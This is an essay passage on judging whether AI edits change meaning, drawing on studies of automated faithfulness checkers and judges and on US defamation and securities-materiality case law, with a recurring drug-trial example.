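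Fewer studies test directly whether two texts mean the same thing. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) had the model Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs, three times each. On average, the judge answered "same meaning" 67 percent of the time when the change should have been harmless and 15 percent of the time when it altered the content. It accepted every change of layout and caught most real changes of content, but it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly be the same question.

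### Scores that favour copying

Most edits copy much of their source, and checkers do badly on such text. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers on 11 collections of claims. When an unsupported claim in a summary or a long answer shared most of its word pairs with the source, the checkers caught it only about half the time. They also tended to reject supported claims worded very differently from the source. Entailment models were supposed to avoid this dependence on wording, but the one Frias tried as a fix also failed.

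Overall accuracy does not show such differences. In Godbole and Jia's study, the two best checkers had similar balanced accuracies, 77.4 and 76.2 percent, but often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets (the study counted one of its 11 collections as four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one checker were flagged by both.

Simplification causes further trouble because it may require an editor to cut details or explain terms. *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification* (Barayan, Camacho-Collados and Alva-Manchego, 2024) gives two examples. One sentence described a parent who enforces her rules through guilt and manipulation. A small model reduced it to "This is a parent," which AlignScore rated 0.97 out of 1. Another sentence said that primary hypersomnias are very rare. GPT-4 explained that hypersomnias are conditions that make people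 sleep a lot and said that the primary kind is rare, and AlignScore rated this version 0.003.

Both scores are what a test of the first direction should produce, because the source entails that she is a parent but does not contain the definition. Testing the second direction as well would catch the first failure, but the explanation would still fail because its definition is new. The reader needs that definition, so a rule for simplification has to allow some definitions without allowing invented facts.

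Barayan and colleagues also had three people rate 45 simplifications from each of two models, and compared the ratings with embedding similarity.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the source | 67% | 80% |
| Ratings of little or no change in meaning | 22% | 40% |
| Ratings of "main idea not preserved" | 4% | 14% |

Llama 3 had a clearly better similarity score. It made fewer changes but lost the main idea more often. The two models' average human ratings were almost identical.

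Mujahid and colleagues tested the same weakness with rewrites meant to keep the meaning, including paraphrases, simplifications and equivalent negations (such as "did not accept" for "rejected"). A sound checker should give each rewrite about the same score as the original. AlignScore's scores for legal summaries dropped sharply after paraphrasing. MiniCheck's scores barely changed for most rewrites, but it handled negations poorly, as did UniEval, another checker. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and nobody checked them by hand, so a few of the lower scores may reflect real changes in meaning.

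Checkers can also be too lenient. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found that most existing metrics regularly rated the preservation of legal meaning higher than people did. The AI judge in *German4All* (Anschütz, Pham and colleagues, 2025) seemed stricter than people about lost information in texts for readers with difficulties, which leave out minor details on purpose. This comparison is rough, because people rated 75 pairs of texts and the judge rated more than 131,000.

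### Verdicts that change

A judge may also give the same summary different verdicts on different runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judges three times each on SummaC's benchmark, where each summary is either consistent or inconsistent with its source. It measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

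| Judge | Self-agreement | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Randomness switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off the randomness in a model's output makes its verdicts repeatable, but did not make them more accurate. Taking a majority vote helped a little, at three times the cost. Averages over many texts are much steadier than single verdicts. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that a judge's results for 28 models hardly changed between runs when it graded 300 summaries from each. A developer comparing models can rely on that stability, but a user checking one edited letter has only a single, less stable verdict.

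Rewording the judge's instructions can change the outcome too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test of two judges on ten questions, two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items and subtracted each judge's ordinary inconsistency to isolate the effect of the wording. The effect was about three times as large for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 as for any of the other tasks, which asked for a choice between two answers. A judge that checks edits should therefore be more consistent if it is asked "Does the source support this claim?" than if it is asked for a faithfulness score, though its consistent verdicts could still be wrong.

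### Leniency towards related models

Developers may use the same model, or two from the same family, to edit a text and to check the result. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. This separates favouritism from quality, since a good answer should rank highly with every judge. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias, so the cause is probably a preference for a familiar style rather than for a particular model's name.

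Other results are mixed. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges, with the sixth close to neutral. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favored models from their own family even when grading by rubric. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth of nine models when it was its own judge and third when GPT-5.6 judged it.

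In these studies, the judges graded answers, not edits. For editing, errors that the editor and judge share may matter more than favouritism. A model that reads "may lower" as "lowers" could make that change and then approve it. A judge from another developer might notice. The risk grows if the judge's scores are also used as a training reward, which a later section covers.

### When every sentence is true

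Some edits pass both directions of the entailment test and still leave readers with a different impression. For example, an editor could swap the two halves of the drug-trial sentence:

> Two of the 40 patients stopped treatment because of chest pain, but early results suggest the drug may lower relapse rates in some adults.

This version makes the same claims as the source, so a question-and-answer check would find the same answers in both. However, the source ended with a warning and this version ends with the benefit, and readers tend to give more weight to whatever follows "but". Writing "only two of the 40 patients" would also keep every number while making the chest pain sound unimportant.

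Changes in tone are similar. In Tran's test, the judge often treated an added emotional opening as a changed message, even though the request after it was the same. That would be a false alarm if the user had asked for a warmer email, but correct if they had asked for a spelling check.

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists other features that make summaries hard to judge, including missing context, merged facts and inferred causes. In the drug-trial sentence, for example, two patients stopped treatment because of chest pain, but the sentence does not state that the drug caused the pain. An edit that named the drug as the cause would add a claim, although many readers would infer it from the source anyway.

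A claim-by-claim check can miss errors created by merging facts. Suppose a trial finds that a high dose lowers relapse rates and that a low dose has no side effects. An editor writes, "The drug lowered relapse rates and had no side effects." A checker that splits this sentence can find some support for each half, but neither dose did both.

Selection is even harder to detect. An editor could shorten a long report by copying ten favourable sentences and leaving out the one about chest pain. Every remaining sentence would be true and fully supported by the original. The entailment test would fail in the second direction, from the edited version to the original, but it would do so for any summary.

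A developer could instead ask an AI judge what a particular reader would conclude from each text. The benchmarks above mostly test whether a source supports a claim, so they give little idea of how well a judge would answer this question. The developer would have to describe the reader in the instructions, because a patient who saw no mention of side effects might assume there were none, while a pharmacologist would probably ask about them.

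## How does defamation law judge an altered quotation?

Defamation law concerns false statements that damage someone's reputation. Courts ask how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand the words, and they treat an altered quotation as false only if the change in meaning is material, or large enough to matter. This test suits AI editing in that it compares two texts and tolerates harmless corrections. But many bad edits harm nobody's reputation, and defamation law offers little guidance on those.

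The U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) is the controlling decision on altered quotations. More than 40 hours of the speaker's interviews were on tape, so the judges could compare much of what he had said with what the magazine printed.

### The interviews and the article

Jeffrey Masson was a Sanskrit scholar who retrained as a psychoanalyst and became projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives in 1980. He grew disillusioned with Freudian psychology, lectured on his own theories in 1981 and lost his job soon afterwards. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him at length and published a two-part article in *The New Yorker* in December 1983, which later became a book. Much of the article consisted of long passages in quotation marks. One reviewer concluded that Masson was a grandiose egotist, and stressed that this portrait came from his own words, not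 Malcolm's.

Masson sued for libel, the written form of defamation. He dropped his complaint about some quotations after the tapes showed that he had said much the same thing. None of the remaining six appeared on the tapes as Malcolm had printed them. Malcolm replied that she had not recorded some conversations, and that she had typed up her notes of them and thrown away the handwritten originals. Masson denied this. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether the case could go to trial, so it assumed that Masson was right wherever the tapes did not show otherwise.

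As a public figure, Masson had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that Malcolm knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this state of mind "actual malice", though it has nothing to do with spite, and carelessness is not enough to prove it. The Court first had to decide what makes a quotation false, before anyone could decide whether Malcolm knew that one was.

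### Two tests that the Court rejected

Masson proposed that, apart from corrections to grammar and syntax, any deliberate change to words in quotation marks should count as a knowing falsehood. The U.S. Supreme Court found this test unworkable. Interviewers who write from notes have to reconstruct sentences. Even those who work from a tape have to add punctuation and make rambling remarks intelligible, and punctuation alone can distort what a speaker meant. A journalist who corrects a name the speaker said by mistake also changes the words but keeps the intended meaning. The Court could think of no way to separate cleaning up from other changes "except by reference to the meaning a statement conveys to a reasonable reader".

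The lower courts had used a much looser test, which protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. They took the phrase from two earlier Supreme Court cases. In *Time, Inc. v. Pape*, a magazine had summarised a government report on police brutality without mentioning that the incident was only an allegation from a civil complaint. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union*, a reviewer had tried to describe how a pair of loudspeakers sounded. The Court had ruled for the publisher both times, because a writer who describes something ambiguous has to interpret it.

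Quotation marks indicate that the writer is not interpreting. The Court reasoned that if a rational interpretation were enough, journalists could attribute to people statements they never made without fear of liability, and readers could no longer tell a speaker's words from the writer's opinion of them.

The Court chose a test between these two. A deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". This test applies the ordinary rule of substantial truth to quotations. Under that rule, courts overlook minor inaccuracies if "the substance, the gist, the sting" of a charge is true. A statement is false if it would affect the reader's mind differently than the truth would.

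*Pape* would be a poor model for AI editing. Omitting that an incident is only alleged makes a claim stronger, just as changing "may lower" to "lowers" does in version 3 of the drug-trial sentence. The Court excused the magazine partly because the government report was itself unclear about how well established the incident was, whereas the original drug-trial sentence is clear that the benefit is uncertain.

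### What quotation marks tell a reader

The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a false quotation can injure someone in two ways. It can attribute a false claim to the speaker, such as an official's admission of a crime the official never committed. It can also show the speaker in a bad light, whether or not the quoted claim is true. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had invented the remark, it could have hurt Lennon's reputation even if the Beatles really were more popular.

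Kozinski's dissent from the appeal court's 1989 decision in Malcolm's favour, in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc*, showed how much quotation marks matter. If Malcolm had written that Masson thought he was the greatest analyst who ever lived, readers would have discounted this somewhat as her opinion. When Masson appears to make the claim himself, readers see a braggart. An AI system that turns a paraphrase into a direct quotation could do the same damage, even if the paraphrase was fair.

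Context can show readers that a quotation isn't exact. In one California case, a television reviewer printed an imaginary conversation between two broadcasters and introduced it as "my impression". The state's supreme court held that no reasonable reader would take it for a real conversation. Labels such as "docudrama" can have a similar effect. Malcolm's article contained no such signal, and *The New Yorker* had a reputation for checking facts, so a jury could find that readers would take the quotations as nearly word for word.

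### The tape beside the print

The Court compared each of the six passages with the closest material on the tapes.

| Passage | In print | On tape | The Court's view of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intellectual gigolo" | Two senior colleagues enjoyed his company but would not take him out in public, like a gigolo | He was "much too junior" for them to be seen with | A jury could find it material |
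| "Sex, women, fun" | He would have made Freud's house a place of scholarship, but also of "sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; earlier in the interview, he talked of "great parties" at the house | A closer question, but one for a jury |
| "It sounded better" | His reason for changing his middle name | He "just liked it" | Immaterial |
| "I don't know why I put it in" | He had no reason for calling psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He said it because "it was true" | Material |
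| "Greatest analyst who ever lived" | Other analysts will call him the greatest after Freud | He holds a position that no other analyst holds | Material |
| "He had the wrong man" | He refused to do the honourable thing and keep silent | He refused to keep silent for several reasons, including a possible return to his job | Material |

The remark about the lecture is the most straightforward. On tape, Masson admitted that his last sentence was "possibly" a gratuitously offensive way to address a group of analysts, so the printed version had some basis. But when Malcolm asked how he came to include it, he said it was true and he really believed it. In the printed quotation, he gave no reason. The Court thought this change could harm a scholar's reputation, since an unpopular conviction is more respectable than an insult added on a whim.

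"Intellectual gigolo" is a harder case because the recorded and printed versions both say that Masson's colleagues liked him in private and avoided him in public. The appeal court had decided that the phrase meant no more than that. The Supreme Court accepted Kozinski's reading, that an intellectual gigolo gives up intellectual integrity for money or some other gain. Nothing in Masson's recorded remark about being too junior suggests dishonesty. A program that checked the printed passage claim by claim could find support for the private friendship and the public embarrassment, but miss the accusation of dishonesty in the word "gigolo".

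Malcolm changed the meaning of the "wrong man" passage almost entirely by cutting. Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, had urged Masson to accept his dismissal in silence. On tape, Eissler's reasons are that this would be the honourable thing to do, that Masson would "save face", and that the archives might take him back in a few years. Masson comments, "Well, he had the wrong man." Malcolm kept the appeal to honour but cut the other inducements. By Kozinski's count, she removed 33 words from a 40-word sentence. Kozinski thought this made Masson look like a swine who would not do the right thing, when he had presented himself as a man who could not be bribed. The Supreme Court agreed that the difference was material.

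Malcolm's cut changed the meaning of a sentence she left intact, whereas deleting the chest pain in version 4 of the drug-trial sentence only removed a claim. A checker that searched the tape for each printed sentence would have found "he had the wrong man" word for word.

The "greatest analyst" passage has a similar problem. It ends with the claim that analysis "stands or falls with me now", which Masson did say on tape. Malcolm told him at the time that this was grandiose, and he replied that it had nothing to do with him, only with the things he had discovered. The printed passage omits this reply and uses the sentence to complete a boast.

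The phrase "Sex, women, fun" shows how successive edits can move a quotation away from what the speaker said. According to Kozinski, Masson said on tape that he would have opened up the house, and that "the sun would come in and there would be people". Malcolm's typed draft added parties, laughter and fun. Someone, apparently Malcolm herself, then crossed out that sentence and handwrote the published one above it. The change from people to parties is fairly small. The published phrase keeps "fun" from the draft but is very different from what Masson said on tape.

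The Court's ruling on "it sounded better" is less satisfying as a judgement about meaning. Masson had explained on tape that his grandfather changed the family name from Moussaieff to Masson in France to hide that he was Jewish. Masson had taken the old name back partly as "a return to the roots", then made it his middle name because his wife did not want it as a surname. The Court held that the printed version conveyed the gist, that Masson had adopted an abandoned family name. That is reasonable in a libel case, because neither version makes him look bad. But a reader of the article would think he chose the name for its sound. If Masson had asked a model to shorten his own account and received "it sounded better", he would have had good grounds to complain. An edit can therefore be immaterial in defamation law and still change the meaning.

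### How the trials ended

After the Supreme Court's decision, five of the six passages could go to a jury. At the first trial, in 1993, the jury found against Malcolm but could not agree on damages (Lynch, 1993, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc*). It found the magazine not liable because Malcolm was an independent contractor and the magazine had not acted with knowledge or recklessness. According to the press-freedom group RCFP, Judge Lynch considered liability and damages too closely linked to separate, so a second jury had to hear the whole case against Malcolm.

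In November 1994, the second jury decided in her favour on every passage. *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine Inc* (Alarcon, 1996) upheld that result on appeal.

| Passage | First jury, 1993 | Second jury, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sex, women, fun" | False, defamatory, and knowing or reckless | Not proved false |
| "He had the wrong man" | False, defamatory, and knowing or reckless | Not a knowing or reckless falsehood |
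| "Intellectual gigolo" | False and defamatory only | Not proved false |
| "Greatest analyst who ever lived" | False and defamatory only | Not proved false |
| "I don't know why I put it in" | False and defamatory only | Not defamatory |

The juries in this table had to decide more than whether an alteration changed a quotation's meaning, so their different verdicts don't show that they disagreed about meaning. The judge had told them that Masson must prove both that he did not make the statement and that Malcolm had deliberately or recklessly altered what he did say so as to change its meaning materially. Malcolm maintained that Masson had spoken the three quotations in the "not proved false" group at an unrecorded breakfast in New York in May 1983, so jurors who believed her, or were unsure, had no need to compare meanings. The "wrong man" passage was on tape, so nobody disputed the words.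 On that passage, the juries differed over Malcolm's state of mind and not, as far as the verdicts show, over whether the meaning had changed.

### Justice White's objection

Two of the nine Supreme Court justices, Byron White and Antonin Scalia, objected to treating an altered quotation as false only if its meaning had materially changed. White argued that quotation marks assert that someone spoke these words, so a writer who knows otherwise has knowingly stated a falsehood. Under the majority's rule, he complained, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." He also thought the rule less manageable than the traditional one, because judges would have to measure differences in meaning that a jury should assess.

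Under White's approach, a judge could still dismiss a case over a knowingly false quotation if the change was harmless to the speaker's reputation. An example would be if Masson had said that his mother spoiled him as a child and Malcolm had knowingly changed "my mother" to "my parents". The majority and White would thus often have reached the same result for different reasons.

The majority answered that libel law has always dealt with substantial truth, whatever the form of the statement, and needs no special rule for quotations. If an alteration leaves the meaning intact, including what the speaker's manner conveys, the speaker has suffered no injury that defamation law compensates. White replied that this shows that a harmless misquotation is not defamatory, not that the writer was honest about the words.

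For AI editing, White's argument is stronger than the majority's. If a journalist passes off version 2 of the drug-trial sentence, the faithful rewording, as a direct quotation, the majority's test does not treat the quotation as false, because the meaning has not changed. But anyone who quotes that sentence in a review, or uses it to analyse the author's style, will be relying on words the author never wrote.

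The majority's practical arguments are also weaker when applied to software. White pointed out that the difficulty of working from notes is no excuse when there is a tape, and that a writer who is unsure of the wording can always paraphrase without quotation marks. A model editing a document never needs to reconstruct a quotation in it, because it has the exact wording.

Many journalists already drew the line where White did. Kozinski cites an internal *New York Times* bulletin from 1984 about a quotation from the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon. Sharon had called southern Lebanon a centre of world terror, then repeated the phrase to say that this centre no longer existed. The newspaper smoothed the quotation by combining the two statements. The bulletin said there was "scant difference in meaning, but a larger difference ethically", and told staff to tidy a speaker's prose only after removing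 the quotation marks. Other guides were less strict. The Associated Press manual of the time advised correcting grammatical slips that go unnoticed in speech but look embarrassing in print.

Kozinski accepted cosmetic changes, such as removing "uh" and false starts. He proposed asking five questions in order: whether the passage claims to be verbatim, whether it is inaccurate, whether the inaccuracy is material, whether it is defamatory, and whether the writer acted knowingly or recklessly. A "no" at any point would end the case. An AI rule could use the first three questions and would not need the others.

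Translation makes altered quotations harder to judge. Kozinski discusses a Spanish-language newspaper whose headline quoted a mayor as calling Hispanic residents *cerdos*, or pigs, when the mayor had said "litterbugs" in English. The court accepted *cerdos* as a fair translation because Spanish has no exact equivalent for "litterbugs". Quotation marks around translated words can show only that the translator chose reasonably. A model that translates an interview could keep the quotation marks and still badly mislead readers about the speaker's tone, as this headline probably did.

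### Exact words in a false context

The Supreme Court remarked in passing that an accurate quotation can distort meaning when taken out of context. A federal appeal court later decided such a case. In 2007 the ABC programme *20/20* showed the television preacher Frederick Price saying that he lived in a 25-room mansion and owned a yacht, a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. The presenter, John Stossel, introduced the clip as a boast. Price had spoken every word, but in a sermon in which he was playing an imaginary man who was rich and spiritually unfulfilled. ABC apologised, but Price sued.

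The trial judge dismissed the claim because Price had a house worth $4.6 million, a Rolls-Royce and the use of his church's jet, so the clip gave a roughly accurate picture of his wealth. In *Price v. Stossel*, Judge Schroeder (2010) held that when a broadcaster presents something as a quotation, the court must compare it with what the speaker said and meant at the time, rather than with the facts. The trial judge had relied on a California case in which a website called one candidate for office a "Dead Beat Dad" and another bankrupt and drunk. The court in that case had rightly compared those statements with the facts because they were the website's own assertions.

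The narrow ruling revived Price's claim over the clip at an early stage and left open whether he could prove damage or intent. But an editing check needs the same method the court used. An AI judge that compares an edit with the facts instead of the source text makes the same mistake as the trial judge.

The case also shows why it isn't enough to check only for exact wording. Suppose the drug-trial report contains the sentence "Enthusiasts will say that the drug works for everyone, but our data do not support this." A model asked for a short quotation returns "the drug works for everyone" and attributes it to the report's author. Every quoted word is in the source, in the right order. To find the fault, the checker has to read the surrounding text and identify whose opinion the quotation expresses.

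### Different readers for different settings

Whether a change matters also depends on who is reading. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air Wisconsin Airlines Corp. v. Hoeper* (2014) concerned a pilot, William Hoeper, who lost his temper during a final training session he had to pass to keep his job. Hoeper belonged to a programme that allowed pilots to carry guns on duty. His employer told the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that protects American air travel, that he might be armed, was unstable and had been "terminated" that day. The airline did not fire him until the next day. Hoeper sued for defamation and won a judgment of nearly $1.2 million.

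The Supreme Court overturned it. Federal law protects airlines that report threats unless they knowingly or recklessly make a false report, and the Court held that the falsehood must be material, as in *Masson*. But the Court judged materiality by the effect on a reasonable security officer instead of the general public. Such an officer would not care whether an angry and possibly armed man had just lost his job or was about to. The test is whether there is a substantial likelihood that the reader would consider the fact important. The Court took that wording from securities law, where the reader is an investor.

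The Court gave the example of someone who warns the TSA, "My adulterous husband is carrying a gun onto a flight." If the husband is faithful, "adulterous" is immaterial to airport security because it has no bearing on the threat, but it would be material in a defamation claim because it affects what his neighbours think of him.

Judges can still disagree after they specify whose reading counts. All nine justices applied the same standard to the airline's remark about Hoeper's "mental stability", but three thought it went too far, while the majority saw no material difference between calling him unstable and reporting that he "blew up".

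How an edit is judged can also depend on the reader. If a model replaces "two of the 40 patients" with "a few of the 40 patients", someone skimming a news summary loses very little, but a drug-safety officer counting side effects loses the figure they need. A chatbot often doesn't know which of them will read the text, so it would have to ask the user or assume the more demanding reader.

### Recent rulings on AI-generated statements

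Courts have so far said little about text that AI systems write or alter. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) noted in July that rulings on generative AI were still relatively few. In the main recent ruling, a Munich court treated AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays with search results, as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

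Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Google failed in July to end a US lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements that an AI system generated. This means only that Google must defend the case.

Both disputes are about false claims rather than changes to a text that a user supplied, and that difference matters under the distinction from *Price v. Stossel*. If a summary is the company's own statement, it would naturally be compared with the facts. A summary that misreported a web page could then create no liability because what it said was true, while one that faithfully repeated a false page could be defamatory. An edited letter is still the user's letter, so it has to be compared with the user's draft.

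### Reputation, fault and the jury

Defamation law's comparison of meanings and the special weight it gives quotation marks both transfer to AI editing, but the rest of it transfers poorly. The most serious obstacle is that it protects reputation. Changing 40 patients to 400 harms nobody's reputation, and making a drug look safer than it is may even flatter the researchers. Defamation law also does not penalize alterations that make a statement milder. Kozinski describes a memoir that quoted a crude insult by Ernest Hemingway, which the publisher replaced with "I don't trust him". The man Hemingway had insulted sued, and the court held that the publisher could not be liable for making the passage less offensive. Yet the edit misrepresented what the memoir's author claimed to have heard Hemingway say. Llama-3.1-8B made the same kind of change when it polished angry messages into polite ones.

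The fault requirement also transfers poorly to rules for AI systems. It protects journalists from ruinous damages for honest mistakes, which is a good reason to limit lawsuits but not to approve an edit. If a model changes a user's report to read that the drug "lowers" relapse rates, the user has the wrong sentence whether the model erred knowingly, carelessly or in some way that fits neither word. Evidence of fault could still matter when judging a developer. Kozinski considered it significant that Malcolm could have checked her quotations, since she had the tapes and no tight deadline. A developer is in a similar position if its system has the source text but never compares the edit with it.

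The burden of proof also favours the writer. Masson lost on three passages because he had not proved them false, but this did not establish that they were accurate. An editing rule could instead tell the model to keep the original wording when in doubt.

A jury also has far more help and time than a model, which has to decide whether a change to a quotation is material before it replies. A jury hears witnesses, learns who the readers were and can deliberate for days over a few sentences. Masson filed his complaint in November 1984, and the last appeal ended in June 1996. In 1991, the Supreme Court had to decide only whether a jury could find the disputed differences material. It held that a jury could do so for "intellectual gigolo" and "sex, women, fun", but it didn't decide whether those differences were in fact material.

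## How does securities law judge whether a change matters?

Securities law governs what companies tell the people who buy, sell or vote their shares. A false or missing fact counts only if it is material, meaning important enough to matter to those people, and the Supreme Court borrowed this test to judge the airline's warning about Hoeper. The test suits AI editing better than defamation law in one respect, because several of the leading cases concern missing facts, like the chest pain left out of version 4 of the drug-trial sentence. But it works only if whoever applies it knows who the reader is and what they have to decide, and an AI editor often knows neither.

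### The total mix of information

The standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969, National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries, and its nominees took five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The board then approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National for National shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). The two companies recommended the plan in a proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes, and the plan went through.

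Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the proxy statement had left out important facts, such as that National's president was also the chairman of TSC's board. The appeal court ruled for Northway, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought "might" was too low a standard, because companies afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which would not help anyone decide.

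Under the Court's own standard, a missing fact matters if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would have found it important when deciding how to vote. It doesn't have to be a fact that would have changed the vote, but a reasonable investor would have to see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

The proxy statement already disclosed National's 34 percent stake, its five nominees and their jobs at National. Shareholders who read this knew that National had influence over TSC, so the chairmanship would have added less to what they knew. The Court refused to hold, without a trial, that omitting the chairmanship was material. It added that omitting the stake and the nominees would indisputably have been materially misleading.

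The importance of a deletion therefore depends partly on what remains. If the drug-trial report also has a table of side effects that lists the two cases of chest pain, a careful reader loses little if the clause is cut. But an editor who considers each passage separately could cut the clause because the table covers it, then cut the table because the clause covers it. Comparing the final text with the source would show that both are gone.

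Northway also complained that the proxy statement left out a number. The statement reported that an investment bank considered the deal fair, partly because TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price of their shares. It didn't mention that the bank had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, when they were trading at $5.25. The table shows how much this matters for one ordinary TSC share.

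| Prices used | Value of the offer | Market price of the share | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| November prices, warrants at $5.25 | $16.19 | $13.25 | 22% |
| November prices, warrants at $3.50 | $13.56 | $13.25 | 2% |
| Early October prices, warrants at $3.50 | $13.25 | $11.63 | 14% |

The appeal court used the second row and concluded that the companies had published the good news and omitted the bad. The companies preferred the third row, arguing that TSC's shares had risen by November because investors had heard about the offer. The Supreme Court left the question for a trial. An AI editor that shortened the bank's opinion to "a substantial premium" could easily repeat the omission, since the phrase doesn't show that the premium depends on a disputed valuation.

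### Weighing probability against size

In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a missing fact about a merger that might never have happened. Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978, it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold their stock after the first denial sued.

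Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on a price and a structure. The Court accepted that this rule would be easy to follow, but thought it would exclude information that investors care about. It said judges should weigh both the probability of the event and its size. Being bought out is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so talks about it can be material at an early stage, even though many of them fail.

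The Court did no arithmetic, but multiplying the two quantities is the simplest way to combine them. Suppose the company developing the drug is worth $100 million. The chest pain has a one-in-ten chance of turning out to be a heart risk that would end the project and destroy $80 million of that value:

> 0.10 × $80 million = $8 million

This expected loss is 8 percent of the company's value. For a company worth $100 billion, it would be 0.008 percent. The calculation can show that the chest pain matters far more to the first company's investors than to the second's. It can't show whether 8 percent is enough to be material, because the Court gave no cutoff.

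In the encyclopedia entry *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, Choi (2008) asks whether the threshold is $1 million, $10 million or some other amount. Choi also warns of hindsight bias, since jurors who know that a merger took place may overestimate how likely it looked at the time. People who review AI edits could make the same mistake. Leaving out the chest pain will look outrageous if it later proves to be a sign of heart damage, and trivial if it proves to be indigestion. The edit is the same in both cases, so reviewers should judge it by what the source text revealed at the time.

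Version 3 of the drug-trial sentence changes "may lower" to "lowers", which raises the probability in the calculation. Suppose an effective drug would be worth $50 million. If investors take "may lower" to mean a 30 percent chance that the drug works, they would value the project at $15 million. If they take "lowers" to mean that it certainly works, they would value the project at $50 million, more than three times as much.

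In this case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a false statement does not make an insignificant fact material. It rejected the appeal court's view that a company's denial makes merger talks material, however preliminary they are, because the talks make the denial untrue. As in defamation law, a change can be immaterial in court and still be a bad edit. If a model asked to correct the spelling of a merger announcement changes the company's founding year from 1968 to 1986, few investors will care, but the user will have the wrong date.

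### Harm without statistical significance

A company that published version 4 might argue that two patients out of 40 prove nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam Cold Remedy, a zinc nasal spray and gel that made up about 70 percent of its sales. According to the investors who sued, doctors and researchers had told Matrixx since 1999 about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. Two of these experts also told the company about earlier research linking zinc to such losses. Matrixx still forecast that its revenue would rise by more than 50 percent, later raised the forecast to 80 percent, and called claims that Zicam caused the problem "completely unfounded and misleading".

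All nine justices rejected Matrixx's argument that reports of harm are not material until there are enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce them. Doctors and regulators often act on other evidence, since a rare side effect may never yield enough data and an experiment to confirm it may be unethical. In 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Matrixx about Zicam based on 130 reports and published research on zinc, without citing any statistically significant data. The Court reasoned that investors could sensibly act on such evidence too.

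The two cases of chest pain in the drug trial would not be statistically significant even if another 40 people had taken a placebo and none of them had stopped because of chest pain. If the drug had no effect, chance alone would put both cases in the same group about half the time. After *Matrixx*, the lack of significance does not show that the company could safely leave the cases out.

Reports of harm do not by themselves show that the company had to mention them. The FDA entered nearly 500,000 such reports into its system in 2009, and somebody becoming ill after taking a drug is weak evidence that the drug caused the illness. The Court told judges to consider the source, content and context of each report. In Zicam's case, the reports came from medical experts, and customers were unlikely to risk losing their sense of smell to relieve a cold when they could buy many other remedies.

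If a small company with no other product issued version 4 as its entire announcement, a court could well find the omission material. The missing fact comes from the company's own trial, chest pain can be a sign of serious illness, and the company's future depends on the drug. The case would be much weaker if the company were a large manufacturer that had published the side effects elsewhere, or if the drug treated a fatal disease for which patients would accept a heart risk. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone which situation applies.

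### Silence and half-truths

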